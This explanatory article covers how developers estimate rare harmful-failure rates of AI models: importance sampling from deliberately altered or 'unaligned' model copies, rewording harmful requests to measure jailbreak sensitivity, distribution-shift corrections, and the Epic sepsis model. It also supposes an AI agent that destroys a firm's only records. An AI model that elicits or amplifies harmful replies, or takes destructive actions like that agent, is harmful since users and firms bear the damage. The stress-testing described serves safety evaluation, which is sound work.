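The Gumbel-tail method needs each prompt's elicitation probability, and counting failures in ordinary replies is a slow way to measure a small one. Importance sampling speeds this up by drawing replies from a copy of the model that someone has altered to fail more often, then correcting for the alteration. Let P(y) be the probability that the original model gives reply y, and W(y) the probability that the altered copy gives it. After N replies from the copy, the estimate is

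p(x) ≈ (1/N) × the sum of P(y) / W(y) over the replies that failed

If the copy gives a particular harmful reply 5,000 times as often as the original does, each occurrence counts as one five-thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as the copy can produce every harmful reply that the original can.

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single batch. Suppose the original model gives the fatal advice in one of every 10,000 replies to some prompt, and 90% of those failures are written as a sentence and 10% as a table. A good altered copy would give the advice as a sentence in 45% of its replies and as a table in 5%, so both would be 5,000 times as common as in the original. A batch of 1,000 replies would then contain about 500 failures, enough to estimate the true rate to within about 3%. Direct sampling would take about 10,000 replies to produce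 a single failure.

A bad copy produces the table in half of its replies and the sentence only once in 100,000. In 99 out of 100 batches, the sentence never appears, and the estimate is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate. In the other batch, the sentence appears once and counts as nine failures, which pushes the estimate to about ninety times the true rate. The average over many batches is correct, but a developer who runs one batch will almost certainly report a rate that is too low. The estimate will also look stable, because all the failures in a batch without the sentence carry the same weight.

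Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error:

variance of the estimate ÷ p(x)² = [(1 − r) + χ²] / (r × N)

Here r is the altered copy's failure rate, and χ² measures how far its mix of failures departs from the original's. The good copy has r = 0.5 and χ² = 0. The bad copy fails just as often, but its χ² is about 40,000, so an altered copy needs a mix of failures close to the original's as well as a high failure rate. Long replies make the mix harder to match, because the weight P(y)/W(y) is a product with one factor for each token (a word or piece of a word). A mismatch of 10% per token, always in the same direction, grows to a factor of 117 over 50 tokens.

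Angell and colleagues make their altered copies by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activations to push it towards harmful replies. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary replies, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison is weak for the rarest failures, because a rate of 1 in 10,000 is based on only about one failure among the ordinary replies.

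They then used the method to see how much wording matters. A language model rewrote each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, keeping the meaning and without trying to attack the model being tested. The estimated probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it went from about 1 in 8 million to 28% in the worst of the 25 rewrites. Some of the lowest estimates, down to a few in a trillion, are far too small to check by direct sampling, and an estimate would also be low if the altered copy missed the common ways of failing. The high estimates are more reliable, because ordinary sampling of the worst rewrites quickly produced harmful replies.

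Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the rewrites to accurately forecast the worst-query risk in the other 70%. But they split the rewrites at random, so the held-out prompts were mostly new wordings of requests already in the evaluation set.

### Newer estimators

Steering requires examples of the harmful behaviour, which are hard to get if the behaviour is very rare. Iterative unalignment, a method from Yang and colleagues, needs no examples. It changes the parameters of a copy of the model by training it on a rough signal that rises as failure gets more likely, such as the probability of a dangerous command. The training also penalises the copy for moving too far from the original, and the penalty grows if the copy's failures start to have very unequal weights in the estimate.

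They tested it mainly on harmless events whose true probabilities they could calculate, such as a particular token appearing somewhere in a text. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, in 50-token texts from the small model GPT-2, it needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the truth 95% of the time, while direct sampling would have needed about 92 million. Even counting the training of the copy, it used about 950 times less computation. Events that required three tokens in any order were harder, because the copy had to cover every order. For the four most common of the five combinations they tried, training the copy took more computation than it saved.

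Weighted ensemble sampling doesn't need an altered copy of the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) borrows the method from physics simulations. The original model starts many replies at once. At set points, the algorithm pauses them and groups them by how likely they seem to end in failure, judging from the model's internal activations. It then duplicates replies in the groups more likely to fail and drops some from the others, adjusting each reply's weight in the final estimate to compensate. For example, if 5 of 100 unfinished replies look risky, the algorithm could continue 50 copies of those and 50 of the rest. Each risky copy then has a weight of 0.001 instead of 0.01, so the test can detect failures ten times rarer.

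Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average no matter how the algorithm groups the replies, although a poor grouping makes it noisier. The developer can also reuse the samples after changing the definition of failure, because they all come from the original model.

A third approach works when a developer has versions of a model from before and after safety training. In Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, the test cases were coding tasks, such as comparing two secret values without leaking information through the time taken. The method, ALE, has three steps:

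- **Amplify.** Safety training changed the probability of each next token. ALE reverses that change and keeps going past the original model, until failures are common.
- **Locate.** It measures how far the outputs have moved at each degree of reversal, which requires no grading, and uses the result to choose a point before the failure rate levels off.
- **Estimate.** It grades about 1,000 replies at that point. The share that failed gives the failure rate there, and the token probabilities of the failed replies show how fast the logarithm of the rate is changing. A straight line then leads back to the safety-trained model.

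Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 ALE estimates with rates they found by direct counting, which went as low as a few in 100,000. Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the counted rate. Like the Gumbel-tail method, ALE relies on a linear trend continuing, but the trend is across versions of the model instead of across prompts.

Reichherzer and colleagues used the same graded replies to compare ALE with importance sampling. On one task where the amplified model never failed in the ways the safety-trained model did, importance sampling gave about 1% of the true rate, while ALE was 31% too high. Where the amplified replies included nearly all the relevant forms of failure, importance sampling was more accurate, and in one such case ALE was five times too high. A developer can't tell these situations apart in advance, because measuring the overlap takes the long direct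 count that both methods are meant to avoid. A large gap between the two estimates does warn that at least one is inaccurate. All the tests used one model, Qwen3-8B, and short pieces of code.

### Scoring an estimate of a rare event

Which estimator is best can depend on how errors are scored. A common rule squares the relative error. An estimate that is too low then scores at most 1, even if it is zero, while one that is ten times too high scores 81. Yang and colleagues object that this favours methods that usually underestimate. In the example of the bad copy, a trial of 20 batches would probably contain no overestimate, so the method would look acceptable. They instead measure errors in orders of magnitude, report the error that 95% of repeated estimates stay within, and count an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

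Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score with an adjustable penalty for underestimates. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

loss = the integral from q to p of (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets the balance between the penalties for underestimates and overestimates. With α = 1.5 and ε close to zero, an estimate ten times too low has the same loss as one ten times too high. With α = 2, the loss for the low estimate is nearly five times the loss for the high one. At any setting, the loss is lowest when the estimate equals the true value.

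One study compared methods for estimating how often small language models rank a given token first, checking the estimates against reference values from more than four billion random inputs. On a balanced score, the study's own method beat an older one on two of three models and tied on the third. On a score that penalizes underestimates, the older method did better because its estimates were systematically too high.

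Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice should depend on the use, and that an audit for catastrophic failures may reasonably prefer overestimates. Schwarzer and Niekum penalise overestimates and underestimates equally, arguing that an overestimate is not a dependable safety margin if its size varies with the shape of the tail. A developer can always add a margin to an accurate forecast. The older method overestimated most for the rarest events, so the size of its safety margin depended on an unknown probability.

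## When the inputs change: reweighting, bounds and their limits

Every estimate so far assumes that users keep sending the mix of prompts that the developer tested. If the mix changes, the most reliable approach is to test a new sample of prompts from it and grade the replies. But before release, the developer has only the old test and perhaps some idea of how use might change. Statisticians have worked out what an old test can still show about a new mix, but each of their results requires an assumption about the change.

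### Reweighting the old test

Under covariate shift, the mix changes from Q to D while p(x), the chance of failure on each prompt, stays the same. The new failure rate is the sum of D(x) × p(x) over all prompts. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) gives

R(D) = the sum, over all prompts x, of Q(x) × [D(x) / Q(x)] × p(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the old mix, in which each prompt has the weight w(x) = D(x) / Q(x). The developer already has a sample from the old mix, so the estimate is

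R(D) ≈ (1/n) × [w(x_1) × y_1 + … + w(x_n) × y_n]

where y_i is 1 if the reply to prompt i failed and 0 otherwise. This is importance weighting, the same correction that importance sampling applies to replies from an altered model, but here the weights apply to prompts. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) credits the assumption and the method to Shimodaira (2000). For any fixed model the estimate is right on average, as *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (2021) notes.

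Suppose medical questions rise from 10% to 40% of the assistant's traffic. Each medical prompt in the test then has a weight of 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, and each ordinary prompt 0.6 / 0.9 = 2/3. The 20 medical failures count as 80 and the 9 ordinary ones as 6, for a total of 86 in 10,000, or 0.86%. The assistant would fail 86,000 times a day instead of 29,000. The developer can calculate this without running any new prompts.

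The estimate is less precise than the old one. A common measure is the effective sample, the number of equally weighted prompts that would carry about as much information:

effective sample = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 10,000² / (9,000 × 4/9 + 1,000 × 16) = 5,000, half of the original. Even this overstates the precision of the estimate, because the failures are concentrated among the heavily weighted prompts. The estimate depends mostly on 20 medical failures, a number that varies by four or five from one test to the next. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 1.2%, about as wide as a fresh test of 2,700 prompts from the new mix would give. *Stratified Learning* (2021) describes how weighting can remove bias while greatly increasing variance, especially when some weights are large.

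Shimodaira also proposed a compromise, raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the weights become 2 and about 0.82, and the effective sample recovers to about 8,700. But the estimate falls to 0.51%, because the flattened weights pull it back towards the old rate. Someone training a model may accept a little bias in return for a steadier result, but a forecast of harm made this way would miss about 40% of the failures.

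The calculation also uses a single failure rate for all medical questions. If users move from questions about colds to questions about children's doses, the share of medical questions stays the same but their failure rate changes. Finer categories would capture this change, but each would contain fewer failures. If every prompt is its own category, the ratio D(x) / Q(x) cannot be measured by counting, since most long prompts occur only once.

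Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, avoid this problem with a statistical model of the prompts. A neural network converts each prompt to a list of numbers. They fit one model to the numbers from an old benchmark and another to those from a new benchmark, then weight each old prompt by the ratio between the two, capping extreme weights. Across nine coding benchmarks and four models of the CodeLlama family, the predicted correctness scores had an average absolute error of 1.1%. That is accurate enough to judge whether a new coding benchmark is worth building, but an error of that size would be nearly four times the assistant's whole failure rate.

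### Prompts that the test never contained

Now suppose the assistant begins to accept photographs of medicine labels, which soon make up 5% of turns. The test contained none. For these inputs Q(x) is zero, so the weight would require dividing by zero, and there is no test result to multiply by it anyway. If the other 95% of traffic keeps its old mix,

R(D) = 0.95 × 0.29% + 0.05 × q

where q, the failure rate on photographs, could be anything from 0 to 100%. The overall rate lies between 0.28% and 5.28%, or between 28,000 and 528,000 failures a day. A program that rescales the old weights to cover all the traffic would report 0.29%, which amounts to assuming that photographs fail exactly as often as everything else.

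Having one example in the test hardly helps. If a single photograph was among the 10,000 prompts, its weight would be 500 and the effective sample would fall to about 390. The estimate would change by five percentage points depending on whether that one reply failed. Importance weighting therefore needs every kind of input that users send to be reasonably common in the test. *Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting* (2021) concludes that one generally cannot learn anything about the new mix from the old when the two have nothing in common and nothing else links them.

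A few hundred graded examples from the new mix can be more useful than thousands of reweighted old ones. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tests a method that lets a model answer only when its confidence passes a threshold, set to keep the error rate below a limit. In one experiment, the questions changed from one multiple-choice test, MMLU-Pro, to another, ARC Challenge. With fewer than 50 graded examples from the new test, the method could not guarantee the limit, so the model answered nothing. With 50 examples it answered 27.7% of questions, and with 500 it answered 70.4%, close to the share it answered without a shift. Adding the old examples to the new ones did no better than using the new ones alone. In a second experiment, between two sets of open-ended questions, no strategy let the model answer anything, including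 reweighting the old examples.

### Bounds on how far the rate can move

A developer who doesn't know the new mix exactly might at least know that it is close to the old one. The change in the failure rate is

R(D) − R(Q) = the sum, over all prompts x, of [D(x) − Q(x)] × p(x)

Since p(x) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when the model always fails on the prompts that became more common and never on the rest. That maximum is the total-variation distance, TV(D, Q), the share of traffic that has moved from one kind of prompt to another. So R(D) ≤ R(Q) + TV(D, Q).

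When medical questions go from 10% to 40% of traffic, 30% of the traffic has moved, so the bound on the failure rate is 30.29%, while the reweighted estimate was 0.86%. The bound is loose because it allows for prompts on which the model always fails. If the developer knew that the model fails at most 2% of the time on any prompt, the same argument would limit the rise to 0.3 × 2%, or 0.6 percentage points. But such a cap would be hard to defend, given how much Angell and colleagues could raise a request's chance of a harmful reply just by rewording it.

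Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, extended the bound to concept shift. Their setting is a yes-or-no classifier, such as a spam filter trained on one person's email and moved to another's. They add a term for how much the right answers themselves have changed. Their version contains twice the total-variation distance, while Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives one with the distance itself. For failure rates, the result is

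R_new(D) ≤ R_old(Q) + TV(D, Q) + the average change in p(x)

As Ben-David and colleagues point out, nobody can measure total variation accurately from samples of arbitrary distributions. Two batches of prompts from the same users would share almost no exact wording, so a naive comparison would put them as far apart as possible. The distance also counts changes that make no difference to the errors. Their main result replaces it with a quantity that can be estimated:

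new error ≤ old error + d/2 + 4 × √[(2v × ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m] + λ

The old error is the one that the test measures. The other terms are these:

- d is the divergence between the two mixes, as seen by a chosen family of classifiers. Take any two classifiers from the family and compare how often they disagree on old inputs and on new ones. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair shows, and estimating it takes no labels.
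- The square root allows for chance in that estimate. It depends on the number of unlabelled inputs from each mix, m, on the flexibility of the family, v (its VC dimension), and on the accepted probability that the bound is wrong, δ.
- λ is the error of the single classifier in the family that does best on both mixes together, added up over the two. If no classifier does well on both, a low error on the old inputs promises nothing about the new ones.

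Neither bound is useful for a failure with a rate of 1 in 100,000, which would occur 100 times a day. The total-variation bound guarantees that the rate at most doubles only if no more than 1 in 100,000 turns has moved. A flu season that moves 10% of the traffic raises the bound to just over 10%, about 10,000 times the tested rate. In the second bound, even with the least flexible useful family (v = 1), a δ of 5% and 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each mix, the square-root term alone adds 19 percentage points. Reducing that term to 1 in 100,000 would take about ten trillion inputs from each mix, or nearly 3,000 years of the assistant's traffic. λ would have to be just as small, and measuring it requires labelled results from the new mix, which the developer lacks. Ben-David and colleagues wanted to explain when training on one mix helps with another, and a loose bound can still rank the options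 for that purpose.

A different assumption works better for rare failures. If no prompt becomes more than c times as common, then no weight exceeds c, and R(D) ≤ c × R(Q). With c = 4, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 can rise to at most 4 in 100,000. But the limit must hold for the prompts that cause failures. A developer can check that no common topic has grown fourfold, but a jailbreak that made up one prompt in a million during testing can spread through social media and become a thousand times as common. A sample of ordinary size would have contained too few copies of it to estimate its original frequency.

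### The worst case over a set of plausible mixes

In distributionally robust evaluation, the developer states its assumption about which mixes of inputs are plausible and reports the highest failure rate that any of them would produce. If medical questions could make up 5% to 40% of traffic, the failure rate ranges from 0.195% to 0.86%, and the developer reports 0.86%.

The worst-case failure rate depends on which mixes of traffic are allowed. If each prompt can become up to four times as common as in the test, the worst mix puts all the traffic on the worst quarter of the test. All 29 failures fit into those 2,500 prompts, so the rate is 1.16%. If instead 5% of traffic can be of an untested kind and the rest keeps the test's mix, the worst-case rate is 5.28%, because every untested prompt could fail. If every mix is allowed, the worst case is all traffic going to the single worst prompt,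 however rarely anyone would send it.

Choosing the set therefore means deciding which features of the traffic can vary, how far, and whether several can vary at once. Records of past use can help with these decisions. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) divided English prompts from WildChat by month, by type of user and by region. They compared the groups using MAUVE, which measures the similarity between collections of text on a scale from 0 to 1. Randomly drawn collections scored 0.96 against each other. Prompts from different types of user scored 0.61 on average, those from different periods 0.54 and those from different regions 0.05. Later prompts tended to be longer, with more instructions about format, and heavy users often reused templates.

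To measure how much these differences matter, they also trained a model on prompts from one group and had it answer prompts from another, for each of 192 combinations. A second model, trained on prompts like those in the new group, answered the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged which reply was better. The first model lost 73% of these comparisons on average. A model can lose a comparison with an answer that is only slightly worse, so this doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 73%.

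The size of a shift was a poor guide to its effect. Measured by MAUVE, types of user differed less than periods did, yet models moved to a new type of user lost about 87% of contests and won 2%, while models moved to a later period lost 44% and won 37%. The study design may explain part of this contrast, since both competing models in the comparisons over time had trained on prompts from the earlier months. Still, a developer who includes every mix within a certain distance of the old one may guard against harmless changes and miss damaging ones. Using recorded mixes, such as the worst month or the worst region, avoids that problem but assumes that the future will resemble something already on record.

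### Estimating accuracy without labels

After release, and sometimes before, a developer may have new inputs but no one to grade the outputs. Many classifiers give a confidence score with each answer, and researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from these scores. The simplest method averages them, but they are often too high on unfamiliar inputs.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC). If a classifier gets 10% of the labelled test items wrong, ATC finds the confidence level below which 10% of those items fall. If 25% of the new, unlabelled items fall below the same level, ATC estimates an error rate of 25%. The estimate can be accurate even if the items below that level aren't the ones the classifier got wrong, as long as their share still matches the error rate.

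They compared the estimates with the true accuracy on image and text tasks. These are some of the average errors, in percentage points, after they had adjusted the models' confidence on the old data:

| Kind of shift | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, images collected in other ways | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, same subtypes of each animal | 10.5 | 4.2 |
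| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes of each object | 29.9 | 18.3 |

As with the medicine photographs, the last two rows cover varieties that the classifier's training data did not include. Every method did much worse there, though ATC was still the best.

Another approach estimates a new model's accuracy after a shift from its accuracy on ordinary test data, using the results of older models. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plotted these two accuracies against each other for many models, on photographs, satellite images and pictures of wildlife among others. The points often lay close to a straight line, even across models that differed in design, size and length of training. To use such a line for prediction, someone must first label data from after the shift and test older models on it. The pattern also broke down in some cases,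 including a set of tissue images and some artificial distortions of photographs.

No improvement in these methods can remove the need for assumptions. Consider a rule that flags any hospital patient with a fever as having sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Among 1,000 patients at the old hospital, 100 have sepsis, and 80 of those have a fever. Of the other 900, 180 have a fever. The rule misses 20 cases and raises 180 false alarms, an error rate of 20%. At a new hospital, half of all patients have a fever, instead of 26%. Nobody has diagnosed them yet. The error rate depends on why the fevers increased:

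| What stayed the same | Septic patients per 1,000 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of sepsis given a fever, and given none (covariate shift) | 167 | 36% |
| The chance of a fever given sepsis, and given none (label shift) | 500 | 20% |
| The number of septic patients and their fevers, while another illness adds the rest | 100 | 44% |

The temperature records are identical in all three cases. Any method that uses only these records must return the same estimate for all three, so it will be wrong for at least two.

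Garg and colleagues prove the general version. If the old labelled data, the new inputs and the assumptions leave two possible sets of right answers, some classifier has a different error rate under each, and the data cannot show which rate is correct. Estimating the accuracy of every classifier is therefore as hard as finding the right answers. If the shift is known to be covariate or label shift, reweighting by inputs or by labels gives the correct rate, but they show that no single method can handle both. ATC avoids this limit only by assuming that its threshold stays valid, which their own results on new subtypes contradict.

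### The same methods on language models

Results for language models are similarly uneven. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) tested ten kinds of change to prompts. Adding typing errors cut accuracy on one task from 96% to 80%, and rephrasing the template of another cut it from 98% to 71%. Depending on the change, the model's confidence in its answer scored between 0.49 and 0.93 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The lowest score came from a rephrasing that reduced accuracy only from 97% to 92%, so a small drop in accuracy did not mean that confidence was still reliable.

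Asking a model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 leading models. The most accurate model was not the best at judging its own accuracy, and several models scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its true chance of being right.

Training a separate part of the system to estimate confidence works better, but it too becomes much less useful on new data. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) used such an estimator to decide which answers could go out without human review. At a fixed threshold, 95% of the approved answers were right on familiar datasets and 88% on six new ones. Even with the best threshold for the new datasets, chosen using their labels, the system could approve only 20.7% of all answers if 95% of the approved ones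 were to be right, compared with 62.1% on familiar data. The other methods could approve at most 0.4%.

Estimates for whole tasks have done better than judgements about single answers. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) finds across 316 prediction tasks that the spread of a model's predictions on unlabelled data is quite informative about how well it will do. *Operadic consistency* (2026) fits a line between the consistency of models' answers and their accuracy on eleven models, then predicts the accuracy of a twelfth from its consistency alone, with an average error of 3.0 percentage points. Like the lines of Miller and colleagues, this one depends on labelled results for other models on the same questions. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that consistency can also mislead, because models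 may agree more after a shift while all being wrong.

Developers may only need to know which groups of users their system serves worst. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, had language models predict the errors of text classifiers on tweets from 15 American cities and reviews from 15 product categories, then ranked the cities and categories by predicted accuracy. The rankings were more reliable when the true differences in accuracy were large and when the predicted errors matched the classifier's real ones. Such rankings are therefore less reliable for a developer whose groups differ by a fraction of a percentage point.

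The fever problem also arises when a model does the grading. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compares corrections for an imperfect grader and finds that the right one depends on which property stays the same when the inputs change. For example, when the true failure rate is 0.21%, about 65% of the replies flagged by the grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity are real failures. If a shift triples the true rate to 0.63%, that share rises to 85%. A developer who still used the old 65%, along with the old rate of missed failures, would report 0.46%. The formula based on sensitivity and specificity gives 0.63%, provided that the grader judges the new replies as accurately as the old ones. That is plausible if users send more of the same questions, but doubtful if they start sending photographs of medicine labels.

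All these studies treat errors of one to ten percentage points as successes or as ordinary failures of the method. Such errors are larger than the assistant's whole failure rate of 0.29%, and the fatal advice is rarer still. Confidence methods also assume that a model is less confident when it is wrong, but a model that helps someone do harm may answer with complete confidence.

### The Epic sepsis model

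Epic Systems' sepsis model shows how several kinds of shift can occur together. Epic, which sells patient-record software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems, released the model in 2018 to score hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

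Wong, Otles and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis prediction model at the University of Michigan's hospital system (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). They followed 27,697 patients through 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (about 7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the alert threshold in use, it flagged 18% of hospitalizations but missed 1,709 septic patients, two-thirds of the total. About one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. The model identified 183 septic patients whom doctors had not treated in time.

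A different mix of patients was only part of the reason. One of the researchers said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise for clinical use. This changes what counts as a failure, so no reweighting of Epic's original patients would have predicted 0.63. The tool's first version also used antibiotic orders as an input, and a score that rises after a doctor has ordered antibiotics comes too late to be a warning.

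Results elsewhere varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65. It attributed 99.7% of the variation between sites to something other than chance, so the pooled figure is a poor forecast for any particular hospital. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In two county emergency departments, the model caught only 14.7% of cases within a six-hour window (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*).

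The pandemic showed that a set of mixes drawn from past records can guarantee little. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts around each health system's first COVID-19 case. In the eight weeks before that case, the share of patients with an alert each day stayed at 9% or 10%. It was 21% three weeks after the case and 23% two weeks later. The hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left fewer and sicker patients, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct, but the researchers did not measure accuracy. Nurses at Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020.

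Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 encounters at four health systems, with the first version running silently alongside. The new version did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This time, Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 predicted the results fairly well. All four sites had adjusted the model to local data, so the study can't show how well it would have performed without that adjustment.

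The result still depends on which cases are included and how they are counted. The study left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model gives no reliable score then. They made up 30% of all septic patients at Michigan, and counting them as missed would cut the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. The AUROC at Michigan was 0.82 when each encounter counted once and 0.72 when every score counted separately. Many published validations of such models count by patient, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

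The four sites also allow a rough trial of reweighting. To catch 60% of septic patients, the alert threshold had to be 14 at Michigan and 35 at MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland. At MetroHealth, sepsis occurred in 1.8% of the encounters studied, 96% of patients without sepsis had no alert, and 20% of alerts were correct. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan, so with the same 60% and 96% rates, about 39% of alerts there would have been correct. Only 13% were, because the model, even after local adjustment, raised false alarms for 17% of Michigan's patients without sepsis. Correcting only for how common sepsis was, the easiest difference to measure, would therefore have given a worse forecast than using MetroHealth's 20% unchanged.

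## One system over time and the average over many: when they differ

The second version of Epic's sepsis model raised false alarms for 4% of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth and 17% at Michigan. The two rates average about 10%, but neither hospital would have that rate, however long it used the model. A test before release usually gives this kind of average, taken over many users or sites at one moment, and it can be very different from the long-run average for a single hospital or user.

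### Two kinds of average

Let h_i(t) be the harm that copy i of a system does on its t-th use, where a copy may be one hospital's installation, one robot or one person's account. The two averages, adapted from the definitions that Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, give for rewards, are

ensemble average at use t = (1/N) × [h_1(t) + h_2(t) + … + h_N(t)], for very large N

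time average of copy i = (1/T) × [h_i(1) + h_i(2) + … + h_i(T)], for very large T

A process is ergodic if these two agree in the long run. In 1931 the mathematician George Birkhoff proved a theorem about when they do. Suppose the process is stationary, meaning that its statistics stay the same over time, and suppose it does not divide into separate groups of histories that never mix. Then, for almost every history,

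(1/T) × [h(1) + h(2) + … + h(T)] → E[h] as T → ∞

Here E[h] is the expected harm from one use, the ensemble average. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have total probability zero. The theorem does not specify how large T must be, so the average over a short history can differ widely from E[h] even when the process is ergodic.

### Adding up expected harms

The formula for H adds up expected harms day by day, and that step does not require ergodicity:

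E[h(1) + h(2) + … + h(T)] = E[h(1)] + E[h(2)] + … + E[h(T)]

The equation holds even when the harm on one day depends on what happened on another. Suppose the assistant in the running example relies on a drug database that breaks down on one day in thirty, at random. The assistant fails 870,000 times on each of those days and never on the others. It still averages 29,000 failures a day, so the expected total for 30 days remains 870,000.

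If failures were independent, the 30-day total would usually be within 2,000 of 870,000, but with the unreliable database there is a 36% chance of no failures and a 26% chance of at least 1.74 million.

A developer therefore needs only the right average for each day to predict the expected total. A test before release gives the average for the first day, but the average for the hundredth day may depend on what happened in between.

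### Accidents that end everything after them

Baumann and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps and earns 90 points, but it goes through a crowd, where somebody destroys the robot on 1% of trips. The safe route takes 20 steps and earns 80 points. On the first trip, the direct route is better, earning about 89 points on average.

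Destruction is an absorbing state, a condition that the robot cannot leave. The chance that it survives n trips is 0.99^n, so the totals develop like this:

| Trips | Robots still working | Direct route, first-trip average × trips | Direct route, true expected total | Safe route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 89 | 89 | 80 |
| 20 | 82% | 1,782 | 1,622 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 37% | 8,910 | 5,649 | 8,000 |
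| 500 | 0.7% | 44,550 | 8,851 | 40,000 |

To find the riskier route's true expected total, multiply 90 points by the chance that the robot is still working after each trip, and add up the results. This total never exceeds 8,910 points, and the safe route overtakes it on the 23rd trip. But comparing equal numbers of trips favours the safe route, because each of its trips takes twice as long. Over equal periods of time, the safe route takes the lead on its 95th trip.

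Baumann and colleagues list absorbing states among the things that break ergodicity, but one of their own theorems implies that this robot's two averages agree in the long run. The theorem covers any process that always ends up in the same set of states and does not go round them in a fixed cycle. On the direct route, the robot always ends up destroyed, so both averages are zero points per trip in the long run. The robot fails only a stricter definition of ergodicity, under which the averages must agree from the first trip onwards. The mistake is to assume that later trips will average the same as the first, and a correct expected value avoids it.

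AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions, can cause accidents of this kind. Suppose an agent destroys the only copy of a firm's records in one task out of 10,000, and 1,000 firms each give it 50 tasks a day. On the first day, about five firms lose their records. Multiplying those five by 250 working days gives 1,250 losses, more than the number of firms. The correct figure is about 710, because a firm that has lost its records cannot lose them again.

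Projecting the first day's accident rate forward therefore overestimates the number of accidents in this case. It can still underestimate the damage if the severity s includes the cost of restoring the files but not the years of business a ruined firm loses.

### Losses that multiply

When each gain or loss is a percentage of the current amount, even a correct expected value may describe almost nobody's experience. In the standard example, a player repeatedly stakes everything on a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Someone who starts with $100 has $225, $90, $90 or $36 after two rounds, with equal chances. The average is $110.25, a growth of 5% a round, but only one player in four is ahead.

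In a long game, heads and tails come up about equally often. One of each multiplies the player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the average is about $13,150, but the typical player has about 50 cents, and about 14% of players have more than they started with. The average is so high because a few players get far more heads than tails.

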